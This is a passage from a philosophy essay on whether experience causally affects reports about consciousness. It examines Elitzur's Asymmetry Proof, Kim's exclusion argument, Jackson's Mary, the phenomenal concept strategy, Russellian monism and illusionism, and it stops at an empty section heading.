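Elitzur accepts that Dennett found a flaw in Moody's way of putting the question. He traces the confusion to two definitions of a zombie:

- a human who *behaves* exactly like an ordinary one but has no qualia;
- a human who *physically operates* like an ordinary one but has no qualia.

If we define zombies by their behaviour, they express bafflement by definition. Dennett's point is then correct, but it doesn't show what physical processes can do. Elitzur prefers to define them by their physical make-up. This fixes only the starting conditions, and physical law then determines what the zombie goes on to say.

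On this definition, asking whether a physical copy of Alice without experience would write her paper is almost the same as asking whether closure is true of her reports (though quantum chance might make the copy behave differently from Alice). So Chalmers can't use the answer "yes" as an independent reason to believe closure, any more than Elitzur can use "no" as a reason to doubt it.

Eccles and others have suggested that the mind acts by settling events that quantum physics leaves to chance. Chalmers notes that someone could in principle test this by simulating a brain, using truly random processes to settle those events. If the mind normally settles them, the simulation should behave worse than a person and fail to produce remarks such as "I am seeing red now". He thinks this outcome is very unlikely. Nobody can yet simulate a human brain in enough detail to check. But if a faithful simulation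 of Alice did write her paper, physical processes would be enough to produce it.

Elitzur rephrases Moody's question to avoid Dennett's objection. He asks whether the bafflement of zombies who behaved just as we do would be consistent with physical law. He thinks "no" would establish dualism and "yes" would establish physicalism, but epiphenomenalists also expect the answer to be "yes".

### The asymmetry proof

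Elitzur thinks that nobody has to wait for an experiment, because logic can show that a zombie's bafflement would differ from ours. He calls this argument the Asymmetry Proof. It takes Chalmers's position as its target and tries to derive a contradiction from it. P is a percept, Q is the quale that comes with it, and the zombie duplicate of Chalmers is called Charmless. The nine steps are, in substance:

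1. Chalmers, who is presumably conscious, says that his P is not identical with his Q.
2. He argues that Charmless, a duplicate with P but not Q, is possible.
3. He says that physical law will make Charmless find a difference between having a percept directly and knowing about the process that underlies it.
4. He says that this difference must produce in Charmless the same bafflement that Chalmers has about P and Q.
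5. Ask Chalmers whether he can conceive of a duplicate of himself who lacks Q. By step 2, he says yes.
6. Ask Charmless whether he can conceive of a duplicate of himself, called Harmless, who lacks Q. By step 3, he must say no, because direct percepts have to occur by physical law.
7. Chalmers can conceive of Charmless, but Charmless cannot conceive of Harmless. So their two kinds of bafflement are essentially different.
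8. So the physical explanation of what happens in step 3 does not explain what Chalmers says in step 1.
9. So step 4 is false.

Step 1 is a fair account of what Chalmers believes. So is step 2, if "possible" means that the description of Charmless contains no contradiction. The proof only works against someone who accepts that zombies are possible, which some physicalists deny.

Step 3 overstates how certain Chalmers was. He imagined an intelligent machine that sees a red tricycle. It has no access to the details of its own sensors, so when someone asks how it knows the tricycle is red, it says it just looks red. If it reflected on this, it might wonder why red looks the way it does. Chalmers thought this likely in a sensibly designed machine, but warned readers not to take his speculation too seriously.

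This matters for step 4, because Chalmers has a much stronger reason than the tricycle for thinking that Charmless would say he was baffled. Charmless's brain is the same as his, and in a closed world the same brain produces the same words. Even if the story about the machine were wrong, Charmless would still say what Chalmers says, because whatever physical process produces Chalmers's words would also produce his. "The same bafflement" is also ambiguous. Chalmers means that his twin makes the same judgments, in the thin sense of being disposed to say and do the same things, not that the twin feels puzzled.

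Step 5 follows from step 2. Step 6 is where the proof fails.

Suppose someone asks Chalmers and Charmless the question aloud. The sound reaches two identical pairs of ears and sets off the same activity in two identical brains. In Chalmers that activity ends with him saying "yes". If closure is true, it ends the same way in Charmless. Charmless could say "no" only if his brain departed from Chalmers's at some point, even though the same physical causes are acting on both, and only someone who already rejects closure can expect that.

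In his book, Chalmers had described his twin lamenting the fate of a zombie twin of his own, who spends all his time worrying about consciousness although he has none. So step 6 contradicts the position from which Elitzur is trying to derive a contradiction. Conscious Entities (2009) made the same objection to the proof as a whole. By definition, a zombie's behaviour has the same physical causes as ours, so if qualia do not cause its talk about qualia, they do not cause ours either. A commenter on the review added that if zombies did speak differently, we would expect the difference to appear much earlier, with zombies never talking about qualia at all.

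Elitzur is right that nobody could make a physical duplicate of Charmless that lacked something Charmless has. Charmless has nothing beyond his physical processes, and the duplicate would have all the same ones. But Charmless does not know this about himself.

Suppose that a man inherits a ring and believes the stone is a diamond, when it is really glass. Asked whether a ring could look just like his but have a glass stone, he says yes, without realising that his own ring is like that. His answer depends on what he believes about the stone, not on what it is. Similarly, when Charmless is asked whether there could be someone just like him without qualia, he says yes because he believes he has qualia, though he has none.

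Step 7 therefore depends on how we read step 6. If step 6 means that Charmless would *say* no, then his behaviour differs from Chalmers's and closure is false. The remaining steps would be unnecessary, but nobody who accepts closure will grant the premise. If step 6 means only that Charmless has no Q for a duplicate to lack, then the two philosophers differ in a way Chalmers already accepts, since one has a true belief about himself and the other a false one. This difference implies nothing about the causes of what they say. The man with the glass ring and a man with a real diamond might give the same answer for the same reason, because each trusts what his grandmother told him. On this reading, steps 8 and 9 do not follow.

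Elitzur also states the proof in a general form, meant to apply to any theory on which qualia do nothing. He says that if a quale is identical with its percept, people must be misperceiving when the two seem different. Misperception follows physical law, so on reflection it must turn out to be obligatory. But we can conceive of qualia being absent.

A physicalist can answer that this last thought is part of the mistake. Physical law may well make people misperceive their percepts, and may also make them think that what they misperceive could have been missing, since a belief that something is optional can itself be compelled.

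### Repairing step 6

Elitzur could drop the claim that Charmless would say no as he is now, and claim instead that a better-informed Charmless would. His own wording suggests this change. In the general form, misperception is obligatory "upon reflection", and he thought that inspecting their brains would rid Flanagan and Polger's zombies of their worry.

In the repaired step, Charmless has a complete account of his own brain, including how he came to believe in Q, and he thinks it through without making any mistakes. He finds that his percepts, and the way his brain keeps track of them, explain everything he has ever believed about himself. Having nothing else to go on, he decides that Q was a confusion and that no physical duplicate could lack anything he has, so he now answers no. Chalmers studies the same account and reasons equally well, but he still has his experience to go on, and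 he still answers yes.

This is better than the original because it gives Charmless a reason to say no. It also fits how other illusions work. Someone who measures the lines in a drawing can learn that they are the same length, even if they still look different.

However, Chalmers and Charmless have received the same information and have identical brains. If closure is true, they will be in the same physical state when they finish thinking and will give the same answer. If both say no, Chalmers has reasoned himself out of a true belief while still having the experiences that make it true. If both say yes, Charmless has reasoned as well as anyone could and will never discover his mistake. Their answers can differ only if Q changes something in Chalmers's brain, which is what Elitzur set out to prove.

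Both outcomes are uncomfortable for Chalmers. He replies that having an experience is evidence for believing in it, so he has evidence his twin lacks, even though they always say the same things. Whether this evidence is enough to justify his belief is a further question.

The discomfort comes from holding both that the physical world is closed and that experience is no part of it, so it does not by itself count against closure. Elitzur gives up closure, but a physicalist can instead hold that experience is physical. If Q is one of the processes in Chalmers's brain, then any exact physical duplicate of him also has Q, and Charmless is impossible.

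## The reply that experience belongs to the physical causes

Elitzur and Chalmers disagree about closure, but both think that experience is not physical. Physicalists and Russellian monists deny this, so they can agree with Elitzur that Alice's sadness helped to cause her paper, and with Chalmers that the paper has a sufficient physical cause. They then have to explain why her sadness seems to her to be more than a process in her brain.

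### The causal argument for physicalism

Physicalists often use closure as a premise. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that physical effects, including bodily movements and the brain processes behind them, always have physical causes, so a separate realm of experience could not influence behaviour. He says there would be no special puzzle about how experience fits into the world if experience and matter acted on each other, as Descartes thought. Epiphenomenalists accept that a separate realm of experience has no influence on behaviour. Papineau finds their view implausible and arguably self-defeating, because it implies that their own experiences have no effect on their opinions. He concludes that experiences are physical states and have whatever effects those states have.

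Papineau and Elitzur thus agree that experience must have some effect on what people think and say about it. Elitzur then uses the non-identity premise to reject closure, while Papineau does the reverse. Papineau moves directly from "physical effects have physical causes" to "nothing else has any influence". That step follows from strong closure, but with only weak closure it also needs the no-double-causing premise.

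The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this step explicit in his exclusion argument. He held that if an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in genuine cases of double causing. He applied this even to the effects of one mental state on another. Suppose a pain causes a worry. The worry occurs because some brain process underlies it, so the pain can cause the worry only by causing that process. By closure, the process already has a sufficient physical cause. So unless the pain is that physical cause, it causes neither the process nor the worry.

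Kim did not become a complete physicalist. He thought that a belief or desire is defined by its causal role, and so can be identified with whatever brain state plays that role, but that the felt quality of pain cannot be defined this way. He concluded that differences between qualities can affect behaviour, since people sort and name things by them, but that the qualities themselves have no effects. His argument sets out the options for someone who accepts closure, and he chose epiphenomenalism for these qualities alone.

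### Jackson's change of mind

Frank Jackson has defended both options. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about what happens when people see colours and talk about them. When she leaves the room and sees colour for the first time, she seems to learn something. Jackson inferred that there are facts beyond the physical ones, and called this the knowledge argument.

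Mary knows how light from the sky acts on the retina and nervous system until the vocal cords contract and someone says, "The sky is blue". She can therefore explain every report of colour without knowing what any colour looks like. If closure is true, and leaving aside quantum chance, she could also have predicted what she would say on seeing her first ripe tomato.

Jackson accepted that qualia make no difference to the physical world. He thought, as Chalmers later did, that pain and the words "It hurts" could regularly occur together because the brain produces both, as a projector produces the image of a fist and then the image of a head moving back.

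Jackson also considered how anyone could infer other people's qualia from their behaviour if qualia do not cause behaviour. A reader who learns from *The Times* that Spurs won can infer that *The Telegraph* reported it too, because both newspapers sent reporters to the match, even though neither copies the other. Likewise, he thought, we can reason from someone's behaviour back to its cause in the brain, and from there to the qualia that the brain also produces.

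Jackson left open whether qualia affect other mental states, and thought they might have to if people are to be aware of them. This is hard to reconcile with his view that qualia have no physical effects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if pains caused the belief that one is in pain, and that belief had physical effects, then pains would have physical effects too. So if Jackson's qualia caused his awareness of them, his view implies that this awareness played no part in his writing about them.

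Jackson later gave up the view in *Postscript on Qualia*. He argued that seeing red leaves a memory trace that sustains a person's knowledge of what seeing red is like. He proposed as a rough rule that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causal origins requires. Mary's discovery has a purely physical causal explanation, so he concluded that what she learns cannot go beyond the physical. He also withdrew his defence based on newspapers, because readers know that two reports of a match have a common cause only because of how newspaper reports in general affect them.

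Elitzur could accept that our knowledge of experience has a causal source. Jackson reaches physicalism by adding that all the causes are physical, and his postscript deals with the alternative in one parenthesis: "Dualist interactionism is false." Someone more confident that Mary learns a non-physical fact could conclude instead that her learning had a non-physical cause.

Jackson, in *Mind and Illusion*, tries to explain why the knowledge argument seemed so convincing. He takes an experience of red to be a state that represents things as being a certain way. A belief in fairies represents fairies, but no fairies need exist. Similarly, the striking redness that dualists appeal to is a property that experience represents, and perhaps nothing has it.

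He also explains why it seems non-physical. Colour vision detects complicated patterns in the light that objects reflect. Finding these patterns would normally take a great deal of collecting and comparing data, but people detect them at a glance, as they do roundness, so colour seems to be a simple feature of things. Since no simple physical feature fits, it seems to be a non-physical one. On this account, when Mary leaves her room she enters a new kind of state, which she can afterwards recognise, remember and imagine, but she learns no new fact about the world. Philosophers who extend this reasoning to experience as a whole are illusionists.

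### Talk about consciousness as evidence against zombies

Elitzur uses people's talk about consciousness to argue against closure, but physicalists can use it to argue that zombies are impossible. Perry (2001), in *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness*, denies that zombies could be physically like us, because he thinks pain is a brain state that makes people say "ouch". Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, says Perry holds that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true, and sees no reason to believe they are possible unless one is already an epiphenomenalist. If Perry is right, anyone who uses zombies to argue against physicalism is assuming the conclusion.

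Chalmers replies that the zombie argument has two premises, that zombies are conceivable and that what is conceivable in the relevant sense is possible. Many physicalists accept the first and many interactionists accept the second, and neither group believes in epiphenomenalism. He also denies that the possibility of zombies implies epiphenomenalism, since interactionists can accept that possibility. Perry is right that a physicalist who thinks pain makes people say "ouch" must deny that zombies are possible, but this gives a dualist no independent reason to do so.

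Yudkowsky (2008), in the online essay *Zombies! Zombies?*, compares three theories. In the first, some unknown stuff of consciousness acts on the world and makes people talk about consciousness. In the second, consciousness happens within physics in a way that nobody yet understands. The third, epiphenomenalism, assumes that there are properties with no effect on particles, that philosophers write about these properties for a separate physical reason, and that the laws of nature happen to make what they write true. Yudkowsky argues that these extra unexplained assumptions make epiphenomenalism less probable than the other two theories.

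His argument does not favour physicalism over interactionism, because both theories explain people's talk by what the talk is about. His preference for physicalism rests on the past success of physical explanations, which is separate evidence. He also relies too much on the rule that a combination of claims is never more probable than one of the claims in it. The rule compares epiphenomenalism only with its own parts, so it does not show that a rival with fewer assumptions is more probable. A theory with one very improbable assumption can be less probable than a theory with three likely ones.

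### Why one process might seem to be two

The philosopher A. C. Ewing told his readers to put a hand on red-hot iron and notice how unlike anything in a physiology textbook the pain is. Perry grants this, but argues that to show that a pain and a brain state are two things, one has to find a property that one of them has and the other lacks. A defence lawyer does this when she proves that her client was in Toledo while the criminal was in Dubuque. It is not enough that the pain seems one way to the person who has it and the brain state seems another way to someone looking at a scan.

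Many physicalists also try to explain why experiences and brain states seem so different. They say that people have phenomenal concepts, which are ways of thinking about an experience directly, by how it feels. Most of our concepts of substances include a description, such as salt being the white, granular stuff that dissolves in water. Someone who knew all the physics could arguably work out that sodium chloride fits that description. But thinking of pain as "this feeling" involves no such description, so nobody could deduce from neuroscience that the firing of certain neurons is pain, even if it is.

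This explanation is called the phenomenal concept strategy. Suppose it is correct, and Alice's sadness is a process in her brain. She can think about it in a neuroscientist's terms or by how it feels, but she cannot reason from one to the other. She concludes that the sadness and the brain process are two things, and writes a paper saying so. Her sadness still causes the paper. She is right that she cannot deduce her sadness from neuroscience, but the reason is that she has two ways of thinking about one process.

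Papineau agrees that people have phenomenal concepts but doubts that they explain the bafflement. Names, like phenomenal concepts, can be used without such a description, and nobody is baffled that Cary Grant was Archie Leach. Papineau thinks the trouble is that people, himself included, find it almost impossible to believe that a pain is a brain process. They slip into thinking of the pain and the brain process as two things, and then naturally ask why one accompanies the other. But this leaves open why the identity is so hard to believe.

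Some physicalists suggest that people wrongly suppose a thought about neurons leaves the pain out, because thinking about how pain feels is a little like having a pain, whereas thinking about neurons is not. Chalmers thinks philosophers are generally good at avoiding this kind of mistake. He also cites Pär Sundström's objection that the same mistake should make people doubt "Pain is my brother's least favourite state", since only one side of that identity evokes the feeling, yet nobody finds it mysterious.

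Perry treats Mary's new concept as a way of pointing to her experience, like the word "this". Chalmers replies with an example in which Jill shows Jack her favourite shape. Jack can think "Her favourite shape is this one", but he can also think "This is a circle", which tells him what the shape is like. Mary can likewise think of her experience in a way that tells her what it is like. Her earlier ignorance also differs from ignorance that depends on pointing. A traveller might know every physical fact and still not know whether he himself is in Australia or America, but an observer who knew the same facts would have nothing further to learn about where the traveller is. An observer who had never seen red, however, could know all the physical facts about Mary and still not know what seeing red will be like for her.

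Chalmers has a more general argument against the strategy, which applies to any feature of phenomenal concepts a physicalist appeals to. If we can conceive of a physical duplicate without the feature, then physics has not fully explained it. If zombies must have the feature, it cannot explain our knowledge of experience, because zombies lack that knowledge. Carruthers and Veillet defend the strategy against this argument in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*. One possible reply is that a zombie's word "consciousness" would refer to whatever brain state normally prompts it, so the zombie's claims would be true of that state. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the zombie would be wrong.

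His argument is about what people know, whereas the argument against closure is about what they say. If physics guarantees that a zombie would have the feature, and the feature leads the zombie to write a paper, then the feature can explain Alice's paper too. A physicalist can therefore use phenomenal concepts to defend closure even if those concepts do not fully explain our knowledge of experience.

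Jackson rejects the strategy for another reason. Scientists found that molecular motion explains everything people had explained by a gas's temperature. Jackson thinks they were right to conclude that temperature is molecular motion, rather than that gases have no temperature, because the concept of temperature specifies what temperature does. If phenomenal concepts do not specify what experience does, it is unclear why we should identify pain with a brain process that explains everything people say about pain, rather than conclude that there is no pain.

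Papineau would answer that chemists identified salt with sodium chloride long before they could derive its properties from physics. They observed that the two occurred together and had some of the same causes and effects. But in the case of pain, the relevant effects include what people say. To find that a pain and a brain process have the same effects, one must already believe that pain makes people cry "ouch", which epiphenomenalists deny.

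### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Physicists describe an electron by properties such as mass and charge, and describe those properties by what they make particles do. They don't tell us what, if anything, the electron is like apart from this. Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, suggest that particles have an inner nature, which is experience or something simpler that makes up experience. On their view, when an electric force moves an ion in Alice's brain, the physicist's equation correctly describes the movement, and the inner nature of the particles produces it.

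Chalmers calls a broader version of this idea realizationism. Suppose scientists explain bafflement reports by the way the brain represents its own states, without mentioning experience. Realizationists say the explanation is correct but incomplete, because in human beings experience carries out some of the processes it describes. Interactionists can hold this view too, if they think experience drives some of the larger processes in the brain. So can physicalists who believe experience is essentially biological. Chalmers thinks realizationism is the most promising approach for anyone who believes experience is real.

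Whether Russellian monists reject closure depends on what "physical" means. Gertler describes two definitions that Daniel Stoljar has distinguished. On the first, a property is physical if physical theory describes it or if it necessarily follows from properties that physical theory describes. On the second, a property is physical if a complete account of the nature of ordinary physical objects requires it, or if it follows from such properties. The inner nature of matter is physical on the second definition, so closure and the report premise can both be true.

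On the first definition, experience is not physical, and it helps cause every physical event that the inner nature of matter brings about, so strong closure is false. But no particle departs from the known laws, no conservation law fails, and Kleiner's mathematical version of closure is still true. Elitzur's conclusion would be true without the consequence that upsets him as a physicist. He would also have given no reason to expect neuroscientists to find anything unusual in Alice's brain.

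Russellian monists still have to explain how the inner natures of particles make up Alice's sadness. Philosophers call a form of this difficulty the combination problem. Chalmers adds that anyone who thinks human experience consists of many tiny experiences must also explain how the combined experience helps cause reports. If the particles' inner natures fully cause Alice's typing, and her sadness is a further thing that they produce, then her sadness has no effect on her typing, just as epiphenomenalists believe.

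### Whether the quality matters or only the structure

Suppose Russellian monists solve this problem, and Alice's sadness is what carries out some process in her brain. The way sadness feels might still make no difference to her paper. The bricks in a wall hold up a roof even if a steel frame could have done so equally well, but their colour makes no difference to the roof. The felt quality of sadness might be like the strength of the bricks or like their colour.

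Chalmers describes a possible world in which the brain processes that go with pain here go with pleasure instead. If the structure stays the same, people in that world burn their hands, feel pleasure, and say, "That hurts, and I can't see how it could be something in my brain." Their experience is among the causes of these words, as the report premise requires, but its pleasantness has nothing to do with their calling it painful. In our world, too, the structure would explain why someone said "That hurts" rather than "That's lovely".

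The report premise, as worded, is therefore weaker than the belief that makes it attractive. People think they say that a burn hurts because of how it feels, not merely because something with a feeling happens to play a certain role in the brain. Chalmers acknowledges that the structure of the brain's processes can seem to explain people's intuitions about consciousness even without consciousness, and that consciousness can then look like a fortunate extra.

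A possible solution is the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch's "phenomenal powers" view, which Chalmers discusses. On this view, experiences are by nature causal powers. For example, one might say that pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels, so pleasure could not take over its role, as it does in the swapped world. The quality of the experience would then matter to the report in the way that the strength of the bricks matters to the roof.

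This reply is harder to apply to bafflement. It is fairly easy to see why something that feels like pain would make someone pull her hand away, but much harder to see why it would make her doubt that the pain is a brain process. Jackson's theory and the phenomenal concept strategy both try to explain such doubts by how the brain represents or thinks about its states. But someone who accepted such an explanation could still wonder whether a different quality in the same structure would have led to the same doubts.

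On a stronger version of the view, only experience could play certain causal roles. Zombies would then be impossible, because nothing without experience could do what Alice's brain does. This would give experience a secure place among the causes of her paper. But many philosophers reject ordinary physicalism partly because they think zombies are possible, and anyone who adopts the stronger version has to give up that reason.

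## The reply that the reports are mistaken

Another possibility is that Alice is wrong. Illusionists think that she means every word of her paper, that processes in her brain made her write it, and that the felt sadness she describes does not exist. Daniel Dennett is the best-known illusionist. Frankish (2016) gave the view its name in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*.

Suppose a man seems to move objects with his mind. Scientists could accept that he has this power and either revise physics to make room for it or try to explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism. They could also assume that it is a trick and find out how he does it. Elitzur accepts that experience is what it seems to be and concludes that physics is incomplete, while many physicalists accept this too but look for an explanation within known science. Illusionists such as Frankish deny that experience is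 what it seems to be and try to explain why it seems that way.

Frankish describes Dennett's own comparison with a computer screen. Someone who drags a file into a folder controls the machine successfully, although nothing inside it looks like a folder. Dennett thinks people find a similar simplification of events in the brain when they look inward. But he stresses that there is no inner screen with a conscious viewer in front of it. The illusion shows in the judgments people are inclined to make about their inner lives.

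### Strong and weak illusionism

Weak illusionists believe that experience has a felt quality, but that people are wrong about some of its features. For example, they may deny that it is private or impossible to put into words. Strong illusionists deny that there is any felt quality, physical or non-physical. They think that introspection leads people to mistake some ordinary physical properties of their brain states for feels. Frankish calls these properties quasi-phenomenal.

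The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey illustrates the idea with an object built by Richard Gregory. From most angles it looks ungainly, but from one angle it looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. A real object makes people see an impossible triangle, even though there is no such triangle in the room.

In her paper, Alice claims that her sadness has a felt quality and that this quality is over and above the process in her brain. Weak illusionists accept the first claim and reject the second, and they can keep the report premise. They include most physicalists who identify experience with a brain process. Strong illusionists reject both claims and the report premise.

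Elitzur does not distinguish these positions. He usually describes his opponents as saying that Alice's quale is her percept and that she mistakes them for two things, which is weak illusionism. Elsewhere he describes physicalists, including Dennett, as trying to prove that qualia do not really exist.

Frankish thinks weak illusionism is unstable. He asks what is left of a felt quality that is not private, intrinsic or ineffable, apart from a physical property that makes people judge that they have such a quality. *What is at Stake in Illusionism?* agrees that there is no tenable position between illusionism and the rejection of physicalism. A weak illusionist can answer that what is left is how pain feels, and that nobody should expect to define this in other words. This answer is reasonable, but she still has to explain how a physical process can feel like anything.

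Philosophers disagree about what illusionists deny. Frankish's *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024) notes that some critics think illusionists deny consciousness itself. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish checked in 2025, describes consciousness as real but not what it seems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the illusion is that there is an extra, non-physical layer beyond what a physical or functional account can explain. Most physicalists would agree that no such layer exists, so this description makes illusionism sound milder than its strong form is.

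Illusionists therefore have to define consciousness carefully. If they define it as something non-physical, they deny something that many of their opponents never believed in, but if they define it so innocently that nobody could doubt it exists, they have nothing to deny. Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, compares the task to sailing between Charybdis and Scylla.

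### What happens to the argument against closure

Strong illusionists explain Alice's paper the way we explain talk of the evil eye, by citing a belief without supposing that it is true. On their view, her brain represents her as having a felt sadness, and this representation is a physical state that helps to move her fingers. The explanation doesn't require any physical event to lack a sufficient physical cause.

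Frankish thinks this also preserves part of the common belief that feelings matter. On his account, the felt quality of sadness affects people as a story or an idea does, by being what their thoughts are about. An interactionist will find this a poor substitute, since the thought has the effect rather than the felt quality itself.

Illusionism is compatible with closure but does not support it. Frankish prefers illusionism to dualism partly because non-physical properties could have no effects in a causally closed world, as ours appears to be, so he cannot then use illusionism as evidence that the world is closed. Illusionism does not imply physicalism either. *What is at Stake in Illusionism?* accepts illusionism but rejects physicalism, partly on the ground that physicalist illusionism removes any rational basis for what people are inclined to judge about consciousness.

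### Why success would end the mind-body problem

Frankish accepts the task Elitzur sets his opponents. He replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining how the illusion arises and why it is so powerful. He offers no detailed theory of his own, so the cause Elitzur asks for is still missing, although there are several proposals for it.

Elitzur thinks that finding the mistake behind our reports would end the mind-body problem, because a misperception is no longer mysterious once people understand it. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions, and nobody thinks philosophers need to work out which way it really faces. Elitzur says that explaining bafflement about qualia in the same way would put to rest every dualist argument since Plato.

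But illusionists do not need to prove, as he asks, that physical law makes any intelligent system say it has qualia. They only have to explain what human brains do. Similarly, a visual illusion may depend on a quirk of the human eye, and scientists can explain it without showing that every possible camera would share it.

Chalmers agrees that illusionism could dissolve the hard problem, but only in its strong form. We can ask why experience accompanies brain processes without assuming that experience is non-physical, private or intrinsic. Weak illusionists deny only that experience has these features, so the question remains. If strong illusionists are right, there is no experience to explain, and we only have to explain why people judge that there is.

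An identity theorist may reply that the weak form is enough. If Alice's sadness is her percept, there is no further question about why the two go together. Elitzur would then be right about what his opponents stand to gain. But this reply works only if the identity is true, and finding the cause of people's bafflement would not show that it is.

### The objection from seeming

Many philosophers think that strong illusionism contradicts itself. *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism* (Maung, 2023) quotes what William Seager calls "the obvious argument". If consciousness is an illusion, it merely seems to exist. But if anything seems to exist, that seeming is a state of consciousness, so consciousness exists. For example, a straight rod half under water is not bent, but there is still an experience of its looking bent. Thomas Nagel, John Searle and Galen Strawson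 have made similar objections. These objections assume that appearance and reality are indistinguishable in the case of felt qualities. *The Realist Dilemma* (Beghetto, 2024) calls this assumption "No-Gap" and argues that illusionists can reject it.

Illusionists reply that "seems" does not always describe an experience. People who say it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe are describing what they are inclined to judge, not necessarily how anything looks or feels. Maung quotes Kammerer's suggestion that an appearance is a momentary disposition to believe something, and that a person's other knowledge does not remove this disposition. "Belief" here means a state defined only by what it does. On this account, it can seem to Alice that she has a felt sadness because her brain represents her as having one, and the representation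 can be false.

Chalmers rejects illusionism but thinks this reply works. His example is people who believe they see everything in front of them in full detail, though their visual experience is detailed only in places. Their illusion is a false judgment that need not involve a fully detailed experience. Strong illusionists extend this account from the missing detail to all of experience. Chalmers finds the result implausible but coherent. *From cacophony to hierarchy* nonetheless attributes the objection from seeming to the 2018 paper in which he rejects that objection.

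Some critics argue that nothing could represent a greenish experience convincingly without feeling greenish itself. Frankish denies this, because he thinks what a representation is about depends on its causes and its role in the mind. The word "green" means green even in black ink, so a representation need not share the quality it represents. But a printed word does not give anyone the impression of seeing green, and illusionists still have to explain why the brain's representations do.

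An illusion also seems to require somebody to be fooled, and *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) raises the question of whether there can be an illusion without a conscious subject. Frankish follows Dennett in replying that the brain contains no inner observer. On this view, many simple systems together react to a representation, and the only audience is the whole person. Alice is fooled in the sense that she judges, writes and argues as if she had qualia. Someone who thinks being fooled requires experience will not accept this, but that repeats the earlier disagreement about seeming.

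### Whether anyone feels pain

Showing that strong illusionism is coherent does not make it likely. Chalmers argues that it is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if it were true, nobody would. An illusionist will reply that this assumes what is in dispute, and that her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers accepts that the theory predicts this, but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious. He admits that the illusionist's side of this exchange is more interesting than his own.

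In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) had already accused other critics of begging the question. He agrees that people have a powerful intuition that felt qualities are real. But because neuroscientists still understand so little, he thinks the rational policy is not to trust that intuition and to see how far illusionists can get.

Frankish also argues that ordinary talk about feelings would still have a point if illusionism were true. A woman leaving a performance of *King Lear* might say that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking. She is talking about a fictional agony, not the actor's gestures. Frankish thinks that talk about the quality of experience is similar, except that most people take the play for real. Chalmers would object that illusionists deny the very pain that we obviously feel. That seems right, and Alice's paper is about sadness in this sense.

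Frankish has a better argument, based on how people form their reports. For felt pain to be beyond doubt, people must have infallible access to it. Any causal process can go wrong, so this access cannot be causal. Chalmers and others call it acquaintance. But people can speak and think about their experiences only by forming representations of them, and that process is fallible. Acquaintance therefore could not make what anyone says certain. A creature that had felt qualities but did not represent them could not report them, remember them or act on them.

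So bafflement reports could be false even if people feel certain of them, but they may still be true. People see tables by a fallible process, and there are tables. Frankish argues that the reports are false because, when something resists physical explanation or can be detected only from one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. He also argues from the fact that people would have the same beliefs about experience whether or not it existed. He thinks that even a remote possibility of error is enough for a strong inference to illusion. This goes too far, because a remote possibility is the best explanation only if the alternatives are even less likely. Elitzur finds exceptions to physical law easier to believe in than the absence of all feeling, and identity theorists don't think they need to accept either.

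Maung argues that a creature can have experiences without making judgments about them. A newborn baby probably makes no judgments about its own experience, but may still have experiences. An illusionist can reply that the baby has sensory states that guide its behaviour, and that it is not yet under any illusion about them.

Maung's other example, from Charles Siewert, is harder to answer. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave people with blindsight, in which they correctly judge what is in front of them without any visual experience of it. Someone with very blurry sight might make no richer judgments about her surroundings, but things still look some way to her. Yet the two do judge differently about themselves, since she would say that she sees a blur and the person with blindsight would report seeing nothing. Frankish can also say that only the woman with blurry sight can introspect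 her visual states, and that the illusion depends on these states and the reactions they trigger.

Illusionists should also be able to explain why their theory strikes almost everyone as absurd. People readily accept that an ordinary visual illusion is an illusion, but few accept illusionism as readily. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, thinks that illusionists need to explain this difference and doubts that existing theories do.

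### Whether illusionism has to be true

Elitzur claims to prove that no error could produce human bafflement. To refute him, an illusionist, like Chalmers with his zombie twin, needs only a coherent account of a possible case in which people make the same reports, none of them has qualia, and every physical step has a sufficient physical cause. If the objection from seeming succeeded, this account would contradict itself. But Chalmers appears to be right that the objection fails, and even if it succeeded, the weak illusionist's account would still be available.

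To answer someone who takes the report premise as a starting point, the illusionist must give reasons to think the premise is false, not just show that illusionism is coherent.

She also needs illusionism to be true if it is to explain the reports people actually make. If Alice does feel sad, she is not making the mistake strong illusionists attribute to her, even if they have correctly described how her brain produces her words. An identity theorist could accept their description and add that her sadness is one of the processes they describe. An epiphenomenalist could add that her sadness accompanies those processes but causes nothing.

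## What physical process could produce reports of bafflement

Illusionists have to explain why people think experience is hard to explain. So does anyone else who accepts closure, because on that view some physical process produces reports of bafflement whether or not they are true. Elitzur complained in 2009 that hardly anyone had asked why people are baffled. In 2018, Chalmers listed more than a dozen proposed answers to this question, which he called the meta-problem.

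He asks for an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, which mention neither consciousness nor anything equivalent, such as qualia. This excludes the answer that people find experience puzzling because it is puzzling and they notice this, since that answer needs an account of experience, which is the hard problem again. He describes the judgments neutrally too. An explanation is good enough if it shows why someone would judge that she has direct knowledge of something in herself that is hard to explain physically. It need not show that this thing is experience, and a zombie could make the same judgment.

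A topic-neutral explanation doesn't have to be physical. Someone could explain how Eccles's psychons lead Alice to write her paper without mentioning experience, but if that explanation were true, closure would be false. To support closure, an explanation must also show that parts of the brain carry out the process. Chalmers also allows that experience might affect the brain in ways that depend on how it feels and that no topic-neutral description could capture, and he would accept an explanation of why this is so as a solution.

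### How many people are baffled

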